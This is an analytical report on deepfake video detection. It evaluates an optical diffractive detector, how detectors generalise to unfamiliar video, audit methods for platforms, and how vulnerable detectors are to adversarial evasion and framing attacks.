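The paper's best result is the close match between simulation and measurement. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point or less on the bench, even though real lenses have flaws and real lasers are uneven. The losses were largest near the edge of the camera's view. On Celeb-DF, two of the 15 positions (4 and 15) did noticeably worse on the bench than in simulation, so a video's chance of being classified correctly depends slightly on where the software places it.

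The Veo 3 result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers fine-tuned the system on 50 Veo 3 clips before the test. This took less than 1% of a full training pass, but it means the test measures how well the system handles a generator it was trained on. The researchers made the fakes by having GPT-5 describe real Celeb-DF clips and Veo 3 generate new clips from the descriptions. If the real clips in the test also came from Celeb-DF, they probably differ from the fakes in resolution and compression, and a detector can score well by picking up on those differences.

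#### How many videos were in the test?

Each test used 21,000 items but only 210 different videos, 105 real and 105 fake. The researchers scored every video 100 times, each time with a new random choice of frames and a new position on the modulator. This is a good test of whether the verdict depends on the frames or the position, but it gives little evidence of how the system would perform on other videos.

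A sensitivity of 99.86% means the system missed about 15 of the 10,500 fake items. Those could be 15 different fakes missed once each, or one fake missed 15 times. As the earlier calculation showed, a test with 105 fakes can't rule out a true miss rate of nearly 3%.

Specificity is just as uncertain. The system wrongly flagged about 450 of the 10,500 real items, as many as if four or five real videos had failed every time. If that is roughly what happened, the true false-positive rate could be from about 1% to 10%, or 10,000 to 100,000 false flags per million real videos. The range would be narrower if the errors were spread over many videos.

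#### Is zero the right threshold?

The paper's figures suggest that most of the accuracy lost with 18 videos comes from the threshold, though the paper attributes the loss to cross-talk from packing the patterns more tightly.

For each test, Kashani and colleagues report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, a measure of how well the scores of real and fake videos separate. It equals the largest gap, at any threshold, between the share of fakes flagged and the share of real videos flagged. If a test has equal numbers of real and fake videos, this distance also gives the best accuracy that any threshold could achieve:

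best accuracy = (1 + distance) / 2

The table applies the formula to the measured distances, averaged over the positions on the modulator.

| Test | Videos at once | Accuracy with the threshold at zero | Best accuracy at any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF | 15 | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| Celeb-DF | 18 | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| Veo 3 | 15 | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Veo 3 | 18 | 95.2% | 97.2% |

The 18-video design separates real from fake slightly better than the 15-video design, perhaps because it uses 16 frames per video instead of 12. Its scores have probably shifted to one side, so zero is no longer the right threshold. An operator could correct much of this shift by running videos already known to be real or fake through the system and setting a separate threshold for each position.

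The last column slightly overstates performance because the best threshold was chosen using the test videos. For a first-line filter, the right threshold also depends on how many flagged videos the next stage can handle.

### Harder face swaps

DeepSpeak is a newer collection in which the makers swapped faces only between people who already looked and sounded alike. The basic design, without diffractive layers, performed poorly on it, with an accuracy of about 77% in the preprint. Accuracy rose to about 87% with one layer and about 88% with two. Two layers raised specificity by about 24 points and lowered sensitivity by about 2. All of these results come from simulations.

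Here too, the threshold seems to explain most of the improvement. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 0.737 without layers and 0.793 with two, which corresponds to a best accuracy of about 87% and 90%. A better threshold alone could therefore have raised the accuracy of the design without layers by about ten points. The layers improve the separation between real and fake, but by about three points of accuracy rather than eleven.

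The published version reports higher accuracy. Optics & Photonics News' *Optical Processor Focuses on Deepfake Videos* (2026), a report on the *eLight* paper, gives an accuracy of 89.0% for the original system on a more challenging dataset, presumably DeepSpeak, and 95.8% with two diffractive layers. If the dataset is DeepSpeak, the design without layers improved by 12 points between the two versions, so the researchers must have changed something besides the layers, perhaps the training or the threshold.

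These newer figures are stronger evidence for the layers, because the error rate falls from 11% to about 4%. The article doesn't say whether the researchers built the layers or simulated them. That matters because a real layer has to line up with the modulator, the camera and any other layer to within a small fraction of a millimetre.

The preprint's results on alignment are reassuring. When the researchers shifted parts of the basic design sideways, accuracy held for shifts of up to about 0.1 millimetres, or 12 modulator pixels. A version trained with random shifts, a technique they call vaccination, tolerated about 0.2 millimetres. Moving parts by up to 2 millimetres along the beam made almost no difference. Parts of a machine in a data centre could drift by small amounts like these as it warms up.

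### Noise, blur and compression

Videos lose quality as people copy, crop and repost them. Kashani and colleagues tested the 15-video design on damaged frames without training it on any. They don't describe these tests as runs on the optical bench, so the results probably come from simulations.

| Damage | Mild | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity above about 93% at most quality settings | Clear drop below a quality setting of 30, where the damage is visible |
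| Blur | Accuracy above about 94% | Above about 78% at moderate levels, falling to about 60% |
| Random noise | Sensitivity above about 95% | Sensitivity below 50% |

The result for noise is the most worrying for a first-line filter, because under strong noise the system misses more than half of the fakes, and those never reach the later stages. Performance starts to drop when the noise has a standard deviation above 0.05. If the paper measures brightness from 0 to 1, that is about 13 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which a viewer would see as grain. Old phones and dark rooms can produce grain like this, and anyone can add it with free software.

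An operator could limit the damage by first measuring the noise and blur in each video, which takes very little computing, and sending the worst videos straight to the slower second-stage check. That would give the second stage more work, and might give it much more on a platform with a lot of poor footage.

The compression result is encouraging but may not hold for real uploads. JPEG compresses each frame separately, unlike a video codec, so it leaves different artifacts. A platform may also compress the same clip several times.

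### How much energy does the light save?

The paper's energy figures are all calculations. For the encoder, the researchers counted 2.7 billion arithmetic operations per frame and multiplied by 12 frames and by 5.5 picojoules per operation, a figure for NVIDIA's RTX 4090 graphics card, to get 178.2 millijoules per video. For the optics, they added up the power ratings of suitable parts, a total of 3.7 to 7.4 watts, and assumed that the modulator would show 120 to 180 patterns a second. With 15 videos in each pattern, the optics would use 1.38 to 4.11 millijoules per video.

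The modulator accounts for about 95% of the optical energy. The laser needs less than a tenth of a watt.

To measure how much energy the optics save, the researchers replaced them with two digital alternatives and kept the same encoder. A simple tree-based classifier used only 0.007 millijoules, but its accuracy was 62.62%. A small neural network used 37.36 millijoules and reached 98.24%, about the same accuracy as the optics. The optics use 9 to 27 times less energy than the neural network.

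That job accounts for a small part of the total energy use. With the encoder included, the optical system uses about 180 to 182 millijoules per video and the digital one about 216, a saving of 15% to 17%. Even if the optics used no energy, the saving would be only 17%.

The bench itself would save slightly less energy, because its modulator showed 60 patterns a second, half the lowest rate in the energy calculation. At that speed, the same power ratings give 4 to 8 millijoules per video and a saving of about 14% or 15%.

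There may also be a digital alternative that uses less energy. The encoder has to produce a pattern to fill about 11,000 modulator pixels for each frame. It could instead give each frame a single score, and software could average the 12 scores, as the detector TwinD does with its own. Averaging 12 numbers takes almost no energy, so if this system were as accurate, the optics would save nothing. The paper's comparison doesn't include such a system.

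The researchers also compare the optics with a "digital twin", a program that calculates exactly how the light would travel. The twin uses more energy than the physical system, and the difference grows with each diffractive layer. This is a fair measure of how much arithmetic the light replaces, but not of how much energy the optics would save over a practical digital detector, which wouldn't need to simulate a laser beam.

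#### A smaller encoder

The encoder uses nearly all the energy, so shrinking it is the obvious way to save more. Kashani and colleagues removed some of its layers without changing the optics. The table pairs each size of encoder with the optical and the digital second half. The digital pairings assume that the digital network would still work with a smaller encoder and use the same energy, which the researchers didn't test.

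| Encoder energy per video | Total with optics | Total with digital network | Saving from optics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 178.2 mJ | 180–182 mJ | 216 mJ | 15–17% |
| 85.3 mJ | 87–89 mJ | 123 mJ | 27–29% |
| 39.4 mJ | 41–43 mJ | 77 mJ | 43–47% |

The percentages rise, but the optics save about the same amount of energy in every row, 33 to 36 millijoules. The larger saving comes from the smaller encoder, which a fully digital system could also use.

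The smaller encoder also raises more false alarms. At 85.3 millijoules, specificity was roughly 85%, and a large second-stage model would use more energy checking the extra flagged videos than the smaller encoder saves. Sensitivity fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a higher threshold might recover some of the specificity. At 39.4 millijoules, sensitivity was 97.45%.

#### What would a platform save?

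A saving of 33 to 36 millijoules per video is very small. Across the 1.4 billion videos that YouTube, Meta and TikTok receive each day, it comes to about 13 to 14 kilowatt-hours, roughly half of what an average American home uses in a day.

The true saving could be several times larger. An RTX 4090 is rated at 450 watts, so it would use 5.5 picojoules per operation only if it performed about 82 trillion operations a second. That is close to its theoretical maximum, and few programs reach it. If real chips used ten times as much energy as the paper assumes, the optics would save the three companies about 140 kilowatt-hours a day, which is still trivial for a company with a data centre.

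The optics also need to be in steady use to save energy. A platform with ten million uploads a day receives about 116 videos a second, while a modulator at 120 to 180 patterns a second can handle 1,800 to 2,700 videos. If the optics ran all day, they would use about 32 to 64 millijoules per video, as much as the digital network or more. The platform could avoid this by queuing uploads and switching the optics on in bursts. Graphics cards also waste power when idle, but the system needs one with or without the optics.

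Optics & Photonics News reports a much larger advantage. It says the version with two diffractive layers beat the best digital detector in the comparison and used around ten times less energy. That figure may leave out the encoder, since the preprint's optics use at least nine times less energy than the digital network they replace. Alternatively, the comparison may have been with a much larger detector. If the optical system still uses about 180 millijoules in total, a detector that uses ten times as much would perform about 330 billion operations per video, which is ordinary for a large network. Most of the saving would then come from the small encoder, which performs about 32 billion operations per video. TwinD, for comparison, performs about 5 trillion.

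### How fast is it?

The modulator in the lab setup shows 60 patterns a second with 15 videos in each, so it could handle 900 videos a second, or about 78 million a day. Eighteen such modulators could keep up with all the uploads to YouTube, Meta and TikTok. These figures are upper limits based on the modulator's refresh rate. The researchers report no test of the whole system at that speed, from video file to classification.

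The encoder must also keep up with the modulator. An RTX 4090 could encode about 2,500 videos a second at its theoretical maximum, or about 1,250 at a more realistic half of that rate, so one card could supply the modulator on the bench. A modulator that showed 180 patterns a second could take 2,700 videos a second, more than one card could supply even in theory. Decoding the files and finding the faces would take additional time.

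Like optical processors, graphics cards work in parallel, and TwinD reaches its speed by processing several videos at once. Kashani and colleagues, however, describe digital detectors as handling videos one after another, and present parallel processing as an advantage over them.

They also point out that a larger modulator could take more videos in each flash of light. The time the light takes would barely change, but each added video needs its own 12 frames encoded, so the number of graphics cards would have to grow in proportion to the number of videos.

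The optics would replace only a small number of graphics cards. To encode 1.4 billion videos a day, the three companies would need about seven RTX 4090 cards running at their theoretical maximum speed, or 13 at half that speed. If the paper used the same energy per operation for the digital network as for the encoder, running that network as well would take one or two more cards, or about three more at half speed. The optical alternative would need 18 modulators, each with a laser, lenses and a camera.

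The comparison would change if the optics could do more of the encoder's work. The researchers tested a smaller encoder and additional diffractive layers separately. Testing them together would show whether the added layers, which use no power, can restore the specificity lost by shrinking the encoder. If they can, an optical filter could run on 85 millijoules or less per video without sending too many false alarms to the next stage.

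## How well do detectors work on video unlike their training data?

A detector can score almost perfectly on a standard test collection and still miss most of the fakes that people share online. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* reports an AUC of 0.9985 for BitMind's face detector on the celebrity face swaps in Celeb-DF, but only 0.82 for the company's general video detector on clips that circulated on social media in 2024. At a threshold that flags 1% of the real clips, the general detector catches only 24% of the fakes.

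### What a detector learns from its training data

A detector learns whatever separates the real clips from the fake ones in its training data, including differences that have nothing to do with fakery.

Detectors can recognize fakes by the traces a generator leaves. Many generators build a picture in a compact internal form and then expand it to full size with a component called a decoder. The decoder leaves faint patterns in the fine detail of everything that family of models produces. A detector that relies on these patterns may fail on a generator that works differently. BitMind's image detector has an AUC of at least 0.999 on 18 of 21 image generators, but only 0.856 on Hourglass, which produces pixels directly. BitMind considers the missing decoder only a probable explanation, because the detector does well on two older generators that also lack one.

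*Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of 212 works, traces many failures to assumptions that no longer hold. Detectors may look for the join between real and fake parts of a frame, which fully generated video lacks, or for a generator's fingerprint, which can change with the next version.

Some differences between real and generated clips come only from how the files were saved. Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, found an extreme case in GenVidBench, a collection of real and AI-generated clips. Compressed video stores some frames whole and others only as changes, either from earlier frames or from frames both before and after. Counting the three types of frame, without looking at the picture, separated real clips from generated ones with an AUC of 0.999.

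Part of this came from the clips' lengths, but the AUC was still 0.945 when the researchers compared the same number of frames from every clip. In a typical real clip, about 9 of 12 incomplete frames drew only on earlier frames, compared with about 3 in a generated clip. A detector could therefore do very well on GenVidBench by recognising the encoder's settings.

*Real Data Lies* describes a similar problem with picture quality. Real and fake clips in the usual training sets differ in quality, so a detector can use quality as a shortcut to tell them apart. The shortcut also works in the tests, which use similar real clips, and this makes the detector seem better at handling new generators than it is.

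### "Generated videos move less"

*Dataset Biases and Shortcut Learning in Motion-Based AI-Generated Video Detection* (Michels, Jorissen and Michiels, 2026) tested four motion-based detectors. In the datasets researchers had used to evaluate them, generated clips tend to have less movement between frames than real ones, so a detector can score well by flagging calm videos. On a platform, that rule would flag a real clip of someone reading at a desk and pass a fake car chase. On a dataset without this difference, all four detectors fell to near chance. A detector that uses frequency patterns in the picture did well on every dataset.

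The amount of movement in a clip isn't a consistent clue. Cakiroglu and colleagues scored clips by average movement alone and got an AUC of 0.66 for the generator CogVideo but 0.21 for Pika, so a rule that tends to rank CogVideo clips correctly would tend to rank Pika clips in reverse. Their cascade's motion stage seems to use more than the amount of movement on CogVideo, because its AUC stayed at about 0.9 when they compared real and generated clips that moved by similar amounts.

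Michels and colleagues also found that the way a detector samples frames can reveal which videos are fake. ReStraV, for example, takes 24 frames from two seconds of video. A real GenVidBench clip at 30 frames a second has 60 frames in that time, but most of the generators produce only 8 to 10 frames a second, or 16 to 20 in two seconds. ReStraV therefore has to use some of their frames twice, and the detector can identify the fakes by these repeats.

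When Cakiroglu and colleagues converted every clip to 8 frames a second, the real clips had repeats too, and ReStraV's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.60. Its features distinguished two collections of real video almost as well (AUC 0.59). ReStraV's accuracy of 0.89 in the earlier cascade test may partly depend on the same repeats, which weakens the case for using it instead of the motion stage.

### Tests on video from circulation

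Clips from social media make a more realistic test because people actually shared the fakes. Deepfake-Eval-2024 collected such clips during 2024, and open-source detectors' AUC on it was about half what it was on academic collections. The table shows results for its videos.

| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best open-source detector, as released | 0.63 |
| Best commercial detector | 0.79 |
| The same open-source detector after training on part of the collection | 0.82 |
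| BitMind, April 2026 version | 0.82 |

BitMind tested its own product, and its lead over the commercial detector is small. BitMind also had an advantage because the fakes were about two years old when it built this version of the product.

At its default threshold, BitMind's detector caught 224 of 385 fakes (58%) and wrongly flagged 59 of 429 real clips (14%). If 1% of a million videos were fake, those rates would give about 5,800 correct flags and 136,000 false ones. At a stricter threshold, it caught about 24% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of real clips, which would give about 2,400 correct flags and 9,900 false ones. The 24% is a rough estimate because only about four real clips in the test scored above that threshold.

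BitMind also ran the same version on 17,039 AI-generated clips from June and July 2026, more than two months after it had finished the detector. The detector caught 80% of them at the default threshold. This test included no real clips, but in two other tests the same threshold wrongly flagged 14% to 16% of real clips.

The detector therefore did better on brand-new fakes than on those from 2024. This may mean that the editing and compression videos go through as they are shared hurt detection more than new generators do. But the new clips came from the same competition that supplies BitMind's training data, so they may have been easier for its detector than other new fakes would be.

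Other results from 2026 are also weak for a first-line filter. When set to catch 90% of fakes, the detector in *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) wrongly flags 26% of real clips. It also works poorly on videos with little movement or a low frame rate. *MotionPhys* (2026) reports that most detectors built on vision-language models do reasonably well on real videos but much worse on fakes. If used as a second stage, such a detector would clear many fakes that the filter had correctly flagged.

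#### Newer face fakes and older detectors

*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten detectors from 2018 to 2023 on fakes made for the study with recent face-animation and face-swapping methods. The detectors and 271 people judged the same five-second silent clips. The best detector had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.93 for people. On fakes made with AniFaceDiff, the detectors averaged 0.49, slightly worse than chance, while people scored 0.99.

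The human scores average the ratings of about 17 people per clip, so a single reviewer would probably do worse. People also missed more than half of the fakes made with the newest methods. The detectors were old, so the test is better evidence of how quickly detectors become outdated than of how good the best current ones are.

At one threshold, a detector called RECCE wrongly flagged 7.5% of the real clips and caught 41% of the fakes on average. The share it caught ranged from 12.5% of fakes made with AniFaceDiff to 57.5% of those made with the face-swapping program FaceFusion.

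### How averages hide whole classes of fakes

Cakiroglu and colleagues report results by generator for their motion stage and for VideoVeritas, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language detector. For VideoVeritas, they give one range for the three generators on which it performs best and another for the three on which it performs worst.

| Generator | Motion stage (AUC) | VideoVeritas |
|---|---|---|
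| CogVideo | 0.90 | 0.92–0.95 |
| VideoCrafter2 | 0.70 | 0.92–0.95 |
| ModelScope | 0.70 | 0.15–0.45 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 0.65 | 0.15–0.45 |
| Mora | 0.56 | Not given |
| Pika | 0.52 | 0.92–0.95 |
| MuseV | 0.45 | 0.15–0.45 |

VideoVeritas had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 over all the clips, but it classified clips from three generators as real with high confidence, which weakens the case for using it as a second stage.

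A cascade of these two detectors would miss most MuseV fakes. Lowering the motion stage's threshold wouldn't help much, because its AUC of 0.45 means that a MuseV clip scores lower than a real one more often than not, so the stage would tend to flag a larger share of real videos than of MuseV clips. VideoVeritas recognises Pika clips well, but the motion stage can barely distinguish them from real ones, so it would have to escalate a large share of all videos to send VideoVeritas most of the Pika clips.

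These are mostly generators from around 2024. Feng and colleagues tested detectors on 13 commercial generators, using versions released between December 2024 and September 2025. They trained the detectors in the table on clips from all 13, so the test included no unseen generators. The table shows the share of fakes each detector caught.

| Generator | VideoMAE | DeMamba | CoCoDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
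| Veo 3 Fast | 89% | 97% | 95% |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 32% | 97% | 91% |
| Hailuo 02 | 63% | 80% | 79% |
| Sora 1 | 86% | 66% | 87% |
| Vidu Q2 | 75% | 100% | 99% |
| Average of all 13 | 72% | 88% | 90% |

DeMamba's accuracy figures imply that its false alarm rate also varied, from 9% of real clips in the Veo test to 42% in the Vidu test and 55% in the Kling test. It was highly sensitive to Kling and Vidu fakes, but it raised far too many false alarms in those tests for a filter.

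The averages give each generator equal weight, but a platform receives far more video from some generators than from others. If half of a platform's fakes came from Kling and the rest were spread evenly over the other 12 generators, VideoMAE's sensitivity would fall from 72% to about 54%. Grok Imagine, the most common generator in Coignion and colleagues' count, isn't one of the 13.

The detectors then did much worse on other collections, even though many of the fakes there came from older generators. CoCoDetect's accuracy fell from 91% to between 57% and 75%. Two of the five other collections contain only fakes, and DeMamba caught 24% of them in one and 27% in the other. On a third, GenVideo, CoCoDetect caught only 24% of the fakes, partly because many clips had fewer than the 16 frames it needs, so it had to repeat the last frame.

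### Compression, resizing and cameras

Video codecs save space partly by discarding fine detail, which contains many of the traces that generators leave. *SynthForensics* (2026) tested detectors on fully synthetic videos of people and found that heavy compression cut the best detectors' scores by more than 30 points. Compression may make lip-sync fakes especially hard to detect, because the altered area is small.

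BitMind measured the effects of compression and resizing on face-swap images. The table compares its detector with SBI.

| Image | BitMind (AUC) | SBI (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Shrunk to 128 pixels | 0.80 | 0.36 |

A platform can avoid the damage from its own compression by running the filter before it compresses the file. But a clip reposted from another app may already have lost detail.

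Processing a video can also cause false alarms. Cakiroglu and colleagues set ReStraV's threshold so that it flagged 5% of one collection's real clips. Converting the same clips to 8 frames a second raised that to 72%. WaveRep, a detector from *Seeing What Matters* (2025) that looks for traces in the fine detail, was more sensitive to the codec. It wrongly flagged about a quarter of the real YouTube clips in a collection that used an older format, but at most 6% after the researchers re-encoded them in the common H.264 format.

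Camera quality also matters, as the earlier tests with lens faults and grain showed. In Hasan and colleagues' test, detectors' AUC was about 0.02 higher on average for high-resolution clips. One detector gained more than 0.08, while two did worse.

There is less evidence on skin tone. BitMind's image tests included FairFace, a photo collection with a balanced mix of racial groups. On face swaps made with the program Inswapper, BitMind's AUC was 0.99 for a collection of celebrity portraits and 0.77 for FairFace. With another program, SimSwap, the AUC was slightly higher for FairFace than for the celebrities, so skin tone alone can't explain the gap. Separate error rates for each racial group would be more useful. These tests don't show whether accuracy varies by language, because BitMind's covered only the picture and Hasan and colleagues used silent clips.

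### Setting the threshold on the platform's own videos

A threshold that works on one collection of videos may raise far too many false alarms on another. Cakiroglu and colleagues set each detector to flag 5% of the real clips in its own benchmark, then ran it on other collections of real video. They also measured how many fakes each detector caught on another benchmark, before and after resetting its threshold using real clips from that benchmark. Resetting brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%.

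| Detector | Highest false-positive rate on another collection | Fakes caught with the old threshold | Fakes caught after resetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion features | 31% | 23% | 9% |
| ReStraV | 90% | 39% | 22% |
| WaveRep | 27% | 95% | 93% |
| New classifier using WaveRep's internal features | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The 90% and 100% figures are worst cases because they come from a collection that stores its clips at only three frames a second. But a platform also receives screen recordings, old phone footage and clips that other apps have converted.

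A platform can control the number of flags without knowing which uploads are real. If the second stage can check 1% of uploads, the platform can set the threshold so that the filter flags the highest-scoring 1%, and adjust it as the mix of video changes. This limits the number of false alarms, but it doesn't show how many fakes the filter misses.

### Do retraining and broader data help?

Retraining does help with new generators. BitMind runs a competition in which some contestants submit detectors and others produce fakes, earning more when their fakes fool detectors. The company uses the results to build new versions of its own detector. It tested three versions on clips from generators that included Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.6 and Wan 2.6.

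| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.936 |

Only the November version had not been trained on these families of generators, so the test shows how quickly BitMind adapts its detector to new generators, not how well the latest version would do on generators missing from its training data. BitMind may also have changed the detector's design between versions. It doesn't report sensitivity at a low false-positive rate for this test.

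Retraining can also make a detector worse on older fakes. After training on the videos in *SynthForensics*, detectors reached an AUC of 0.94 on generators they hadn't seen but did worse on traditional face manipulations. An operator could run the old detector alongside the new one and flag any video that either one flags. That would take more computing, and if each detector wrongly flagged 1% of real videos, the pair could wrongly flag up to 2%.

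Combining different networks can reduce blind spots. BitMind's image detector combines four, and on a test with 31 kinds of fake, each network did badly on at least one kind. One network had an AUC of only 0.21 on a standard set of face swaps, while two others scored 0.95. The combined system never fell below 0.85, but on badly degraded face swaps it did worse than its best single network.

Better training data can also keep a detector from learning shortcuts. *Seeing What Matters* makes fakes for WaveRep's training by passing real videos through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. The real and fake versions show the same scene, so the detector can't use the subject as a clue. The method also swaps frequency bands, which hold coarser or finer detail, between the two versions to direct the detector towards the bands that best distinguish real from fake.

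WaveRep transferred best between two benchmarks, with an AUC of 0.996 on GenVidBench and 0.981 on *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), which converts all its videos to the same codec. Its training data included videos from two of the five generators in the second benchmark, so the scores may overstate how well it handles new generators. It did poorly in Liu and colleagues' test, where it caught only 14% of the fakes at a 1% false-positive rate.

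### Auditing the videos that pass

To estimate how many fakes the filter misses, an operator can closely examine a random sample of the videos it passed. Suppose 1% of uploads are fake and the filter misses 40% of them. About 0.4% of the passed videos would then be fake, so a sample of 10,000 would contain about 40, enough to estimate the number of missed fakes to within about 30%. At one minute per video, checking the sample would take one person about a month.

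The method is impractical when fakes are very rare. If one upload in 11,000 is fake and the filter misses 40% of those, a sample of 10,000 videos would probably contain no missed fakes. To find 40 missed fakes, one person would have to check about 1.1 million videos, which would take roughly ten years.

An operator could audit a larger share of the videos that scored just below the threshold, where missed fakes are more likely, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Missed fakes that scored far below the threshold would then be the hardest to count. If the audit covers one in 100 of the videos near the threshold and one in 100,000 of the rest, each fake found among the rest adds 100,000 to the estimated number of missed fakes, so finding one more or one fewer could greatly change the estimate.

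Auditors also make mistakes. If reviewers recognise only half of the newest fakes, as in Hasan and colleagues' test, the audit will miss the other half. If they also call 1% of real videos fake, they will wrongly flag about 100 videos in a sample of 10,000, so someone has to check each flagged video carefully. Using VideoVeritas to audit MuseV clips would be even worse, because it misses most of them.

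Planting known fakes avoids these problems. The operator makes clips with every generator it can get, processes them the way other apps would and records how many the filter flags. With 300 clips per generator, the margin of error on each detection rate is at most about six percentage points, however rare fakes are on the platform. But the operator can't plant fakes from generators it doesn't know about, so it still needs random audits to find new generators.

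## Can a filter withstand people who try to evade it?

Most detectors can't withstand a skilled attacker. In recent tests, detectors not designed to resist attacks missed nearly every fake after changes too small to see. Training a filter on attacked video makes it much harder to evade, at least for video like its training data. Kashani and colleagues claim that optical hardware is harder to attack, but this is still largely untested.

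An attacker may also want a detector to flag real footage. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) calls this "framing" and calls hiding a fake "evasion". Someone could use a framed copy to dismiss a genuine recording, or upload thousands of framed clips to overload the second stage.

### What does the attacker know?

A threat model describes what an attacker knows and can do. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete detector and can calculate how every pixel affects its score. This is realistic if a platform uses a published detector or someone leaks a private one. In a query-based black-box attack, the attacker can only submit videos and learn from the results. A transfer attack needs no access to the target detector. The attacker finds changes to a video that fool a similar detector and relies on the target having the same weakness.

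*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) compared white-box and transfer attacks on five face detectors, all trained on the standard collection FaceForensics++. The attacks changed no pixel by more than nine steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The table shows the share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified under the strongest of three attacks.

| Detector the attacker worked on | FaceForensics++ images | Celeb-DF images |
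|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 99.6% | 65.1% |
| One with a different design | 89.8% | 66.7% |

On FaceForensics++, attackers who didn't know the detector's design did only about ten points worse than those who did. But their substitute models were all trained on the same data as the target detectors, and a real outsider might not have that data.

The Celeb-DF results are harder to interpret because they include images that the detectors would have misclassified anyway. Before any attack, the detectors' average AUC was 0.80 on Celeb-DF, compared with 0.95 on FaceForensics++. After the other two attacks, the detectors misclassified 46% to 52% of the Celeb-DF images, about as many as guessing would.

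Cakiroglu and colleagues also tried a query attack that uses only a detector's scores and is limited to 1,000 tries per clip. In one example, a change of one grey level let a fake video of an invented senator evade STREAM, a detector that reads the compressed file. A platform normally reveals only whether a video stays up, so an attacker would probably need more tries.

### Why do such small changes work?

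A simple detector could multiply each of the 150,000 or so colour values in a small frame by a weight and add up the results, with weights that are all the same size but some positive and some negative. If each value goes up or down by one grey level at random, most of the effects cancel out. If each value instead changes by one grey level in whichever direction pushes the total the same way, the total moves nearly 400 times as far, although the change to each pixel is just as small.

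Real networks are more complicated, but for very small changes they often behave much like this sum. Serrano and colleagues think deepfake detectors are especially vulnerable because they rely on faint traces that a small change can disturb.

Cakiroglu and colleagues describe robustness with two quantities. A clip's margin is the distance between its score and the threshold. An attack's reach is the farthest it can move that score with changes of a given size, ε. A flagged fake stays flagged whatever the attacker does within that limit if

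margin ≥ reach(ε)

In the tests, the reach grew almost in proportion to ε, so dividing a clip's margin by the reach at one grey level gives roughly the size of change that flips the verdict. For a typical fake, this was 0.08 grey levels with STREAM, which is less than the smallest possible change to a pixel, and 5.3 to 8.4 grey levels with detectors built on an image network trained on attacked pictures.

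Lowering the threshold gives fakes more margin and real videos less, which makes the filter harder to evade but easier to flood with false alarms. With a detector like STREAM, an attacker's reach is so large that moving the threshold would make little difference.

### How do detectors fare under attack?

*Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025) reports that the accuracy of every existing image detector it tested collapsed under invisible changes, in several cases to zero. *CivicBench* provides similar evidence for video and also tests framing. It contains 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians and 2,632 real clips of speeches, briefings, legislatures and protests.

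The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the real clips and gave the attacker full access to the detector. The table includes their own detector, Tau-Anchor, which they trained on attacked clips, and a simpler one built on a hardened image network.

| Detector | Fakes flagged, no attack | Fakes flagged, 1 grey level | Fakes flagged, 4 grey levels | Real clips flagged, 1 grey level | Real clips flagged, 4 grey levels |
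|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | 36% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| STREAM | 31% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| MV-MobileNet (motion data) | 9% | 5% | 4% | 35% | 57% |
| Hardened image network | 39% | 34% | 24% | 22% | 62% |
| Tau-Anchor | 78% | 73% | 59% | 12% | 22% |

The ordinary detectors were already poor filters for political video before the attack. The samples were also small, with only 69 real clips for each detector except Tau-Anchor, but a result of 69 out of 69 leaves little doubt.

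MV-MobileNet looks harder to frame than STREAM, but it detects so few fakes that this is of little use. Motion data is also easy to disturb, because the codec's second-best match for a block is often almost as good as the best. Only 5% to 11% of blocks were certain to keep the same motion vector after a change of one grey level. The motion stage in *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* uses such data, so it is probably vulnerable too, although the researchers didn't attack it directly.

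Compression removes some attacks. About 74% of the evasions that worked against STREAM survived ordinary re-encoding, and 45% survived conversion to 360 pixels high. But attacks designed to survive that conversion, with pixel changes of four grey levels, still made STREAM flag 38% of real clips as fake.

This complicates the earlier advice to run the filter before the platform compresses a file, because the file at that point still contains the attack as well as the traces of generation. A platform could score the file before and after compression and examine more closely any video whose two scores differ a lot. Ordinary compression would also cause some large differences, so this would add false alarms.

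### What makes a screen a special target?

Unlike a forensic examiner, who can choose different tests for different files, a filter runs the same test on every upload. So once someone finds a change that fools it, the same change may work on many other clips until the operator updates the filter.

Attackers can also learn a filter's decisions by seeing which videos the platform publishes. If a filter catches 95% of fakes and an attacker makes 20 attempts with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, because versions of the same fake tend to get similar scores. But an attacker who learns from each result may do better than one who makes changes at random.

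The second stage never receives the fakes that the filter misses. If an attack reduces the filter's sensitivity to zero, the platform can catch fakes only among the videos it checks for other reasons, such as their reach or a random audit.

#### Flooding the second stage

Framing can also cause missed fakes. Suppose a filter checks a million videos, 1,000 of them fake. It catches 900 of the fakes and wrongly flags 9,990 real videos. The second stage can check 11,000 videos, so it checks every flagged video.

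An attacker now adds 11,000 framed videos, about 1% of the total, and the filter flags them all. The second stage can then check only half of the flagged videos, so if it picks them at random, it will examine about 450 of the fakes instead of 900. If the filter had flagged only 14% of the framed videos, as Tau-Anchor did at two grey levels, the second stage would still examine about 800.

A platform may not notice the problem if it adjusts the threshold to flag a fixed share of uploads, as suggested earlier for keeping the workload steady. The framed videos would take up part of that share and push the threshold higher. The queue would stay the same length while more fakes passed unflagged.

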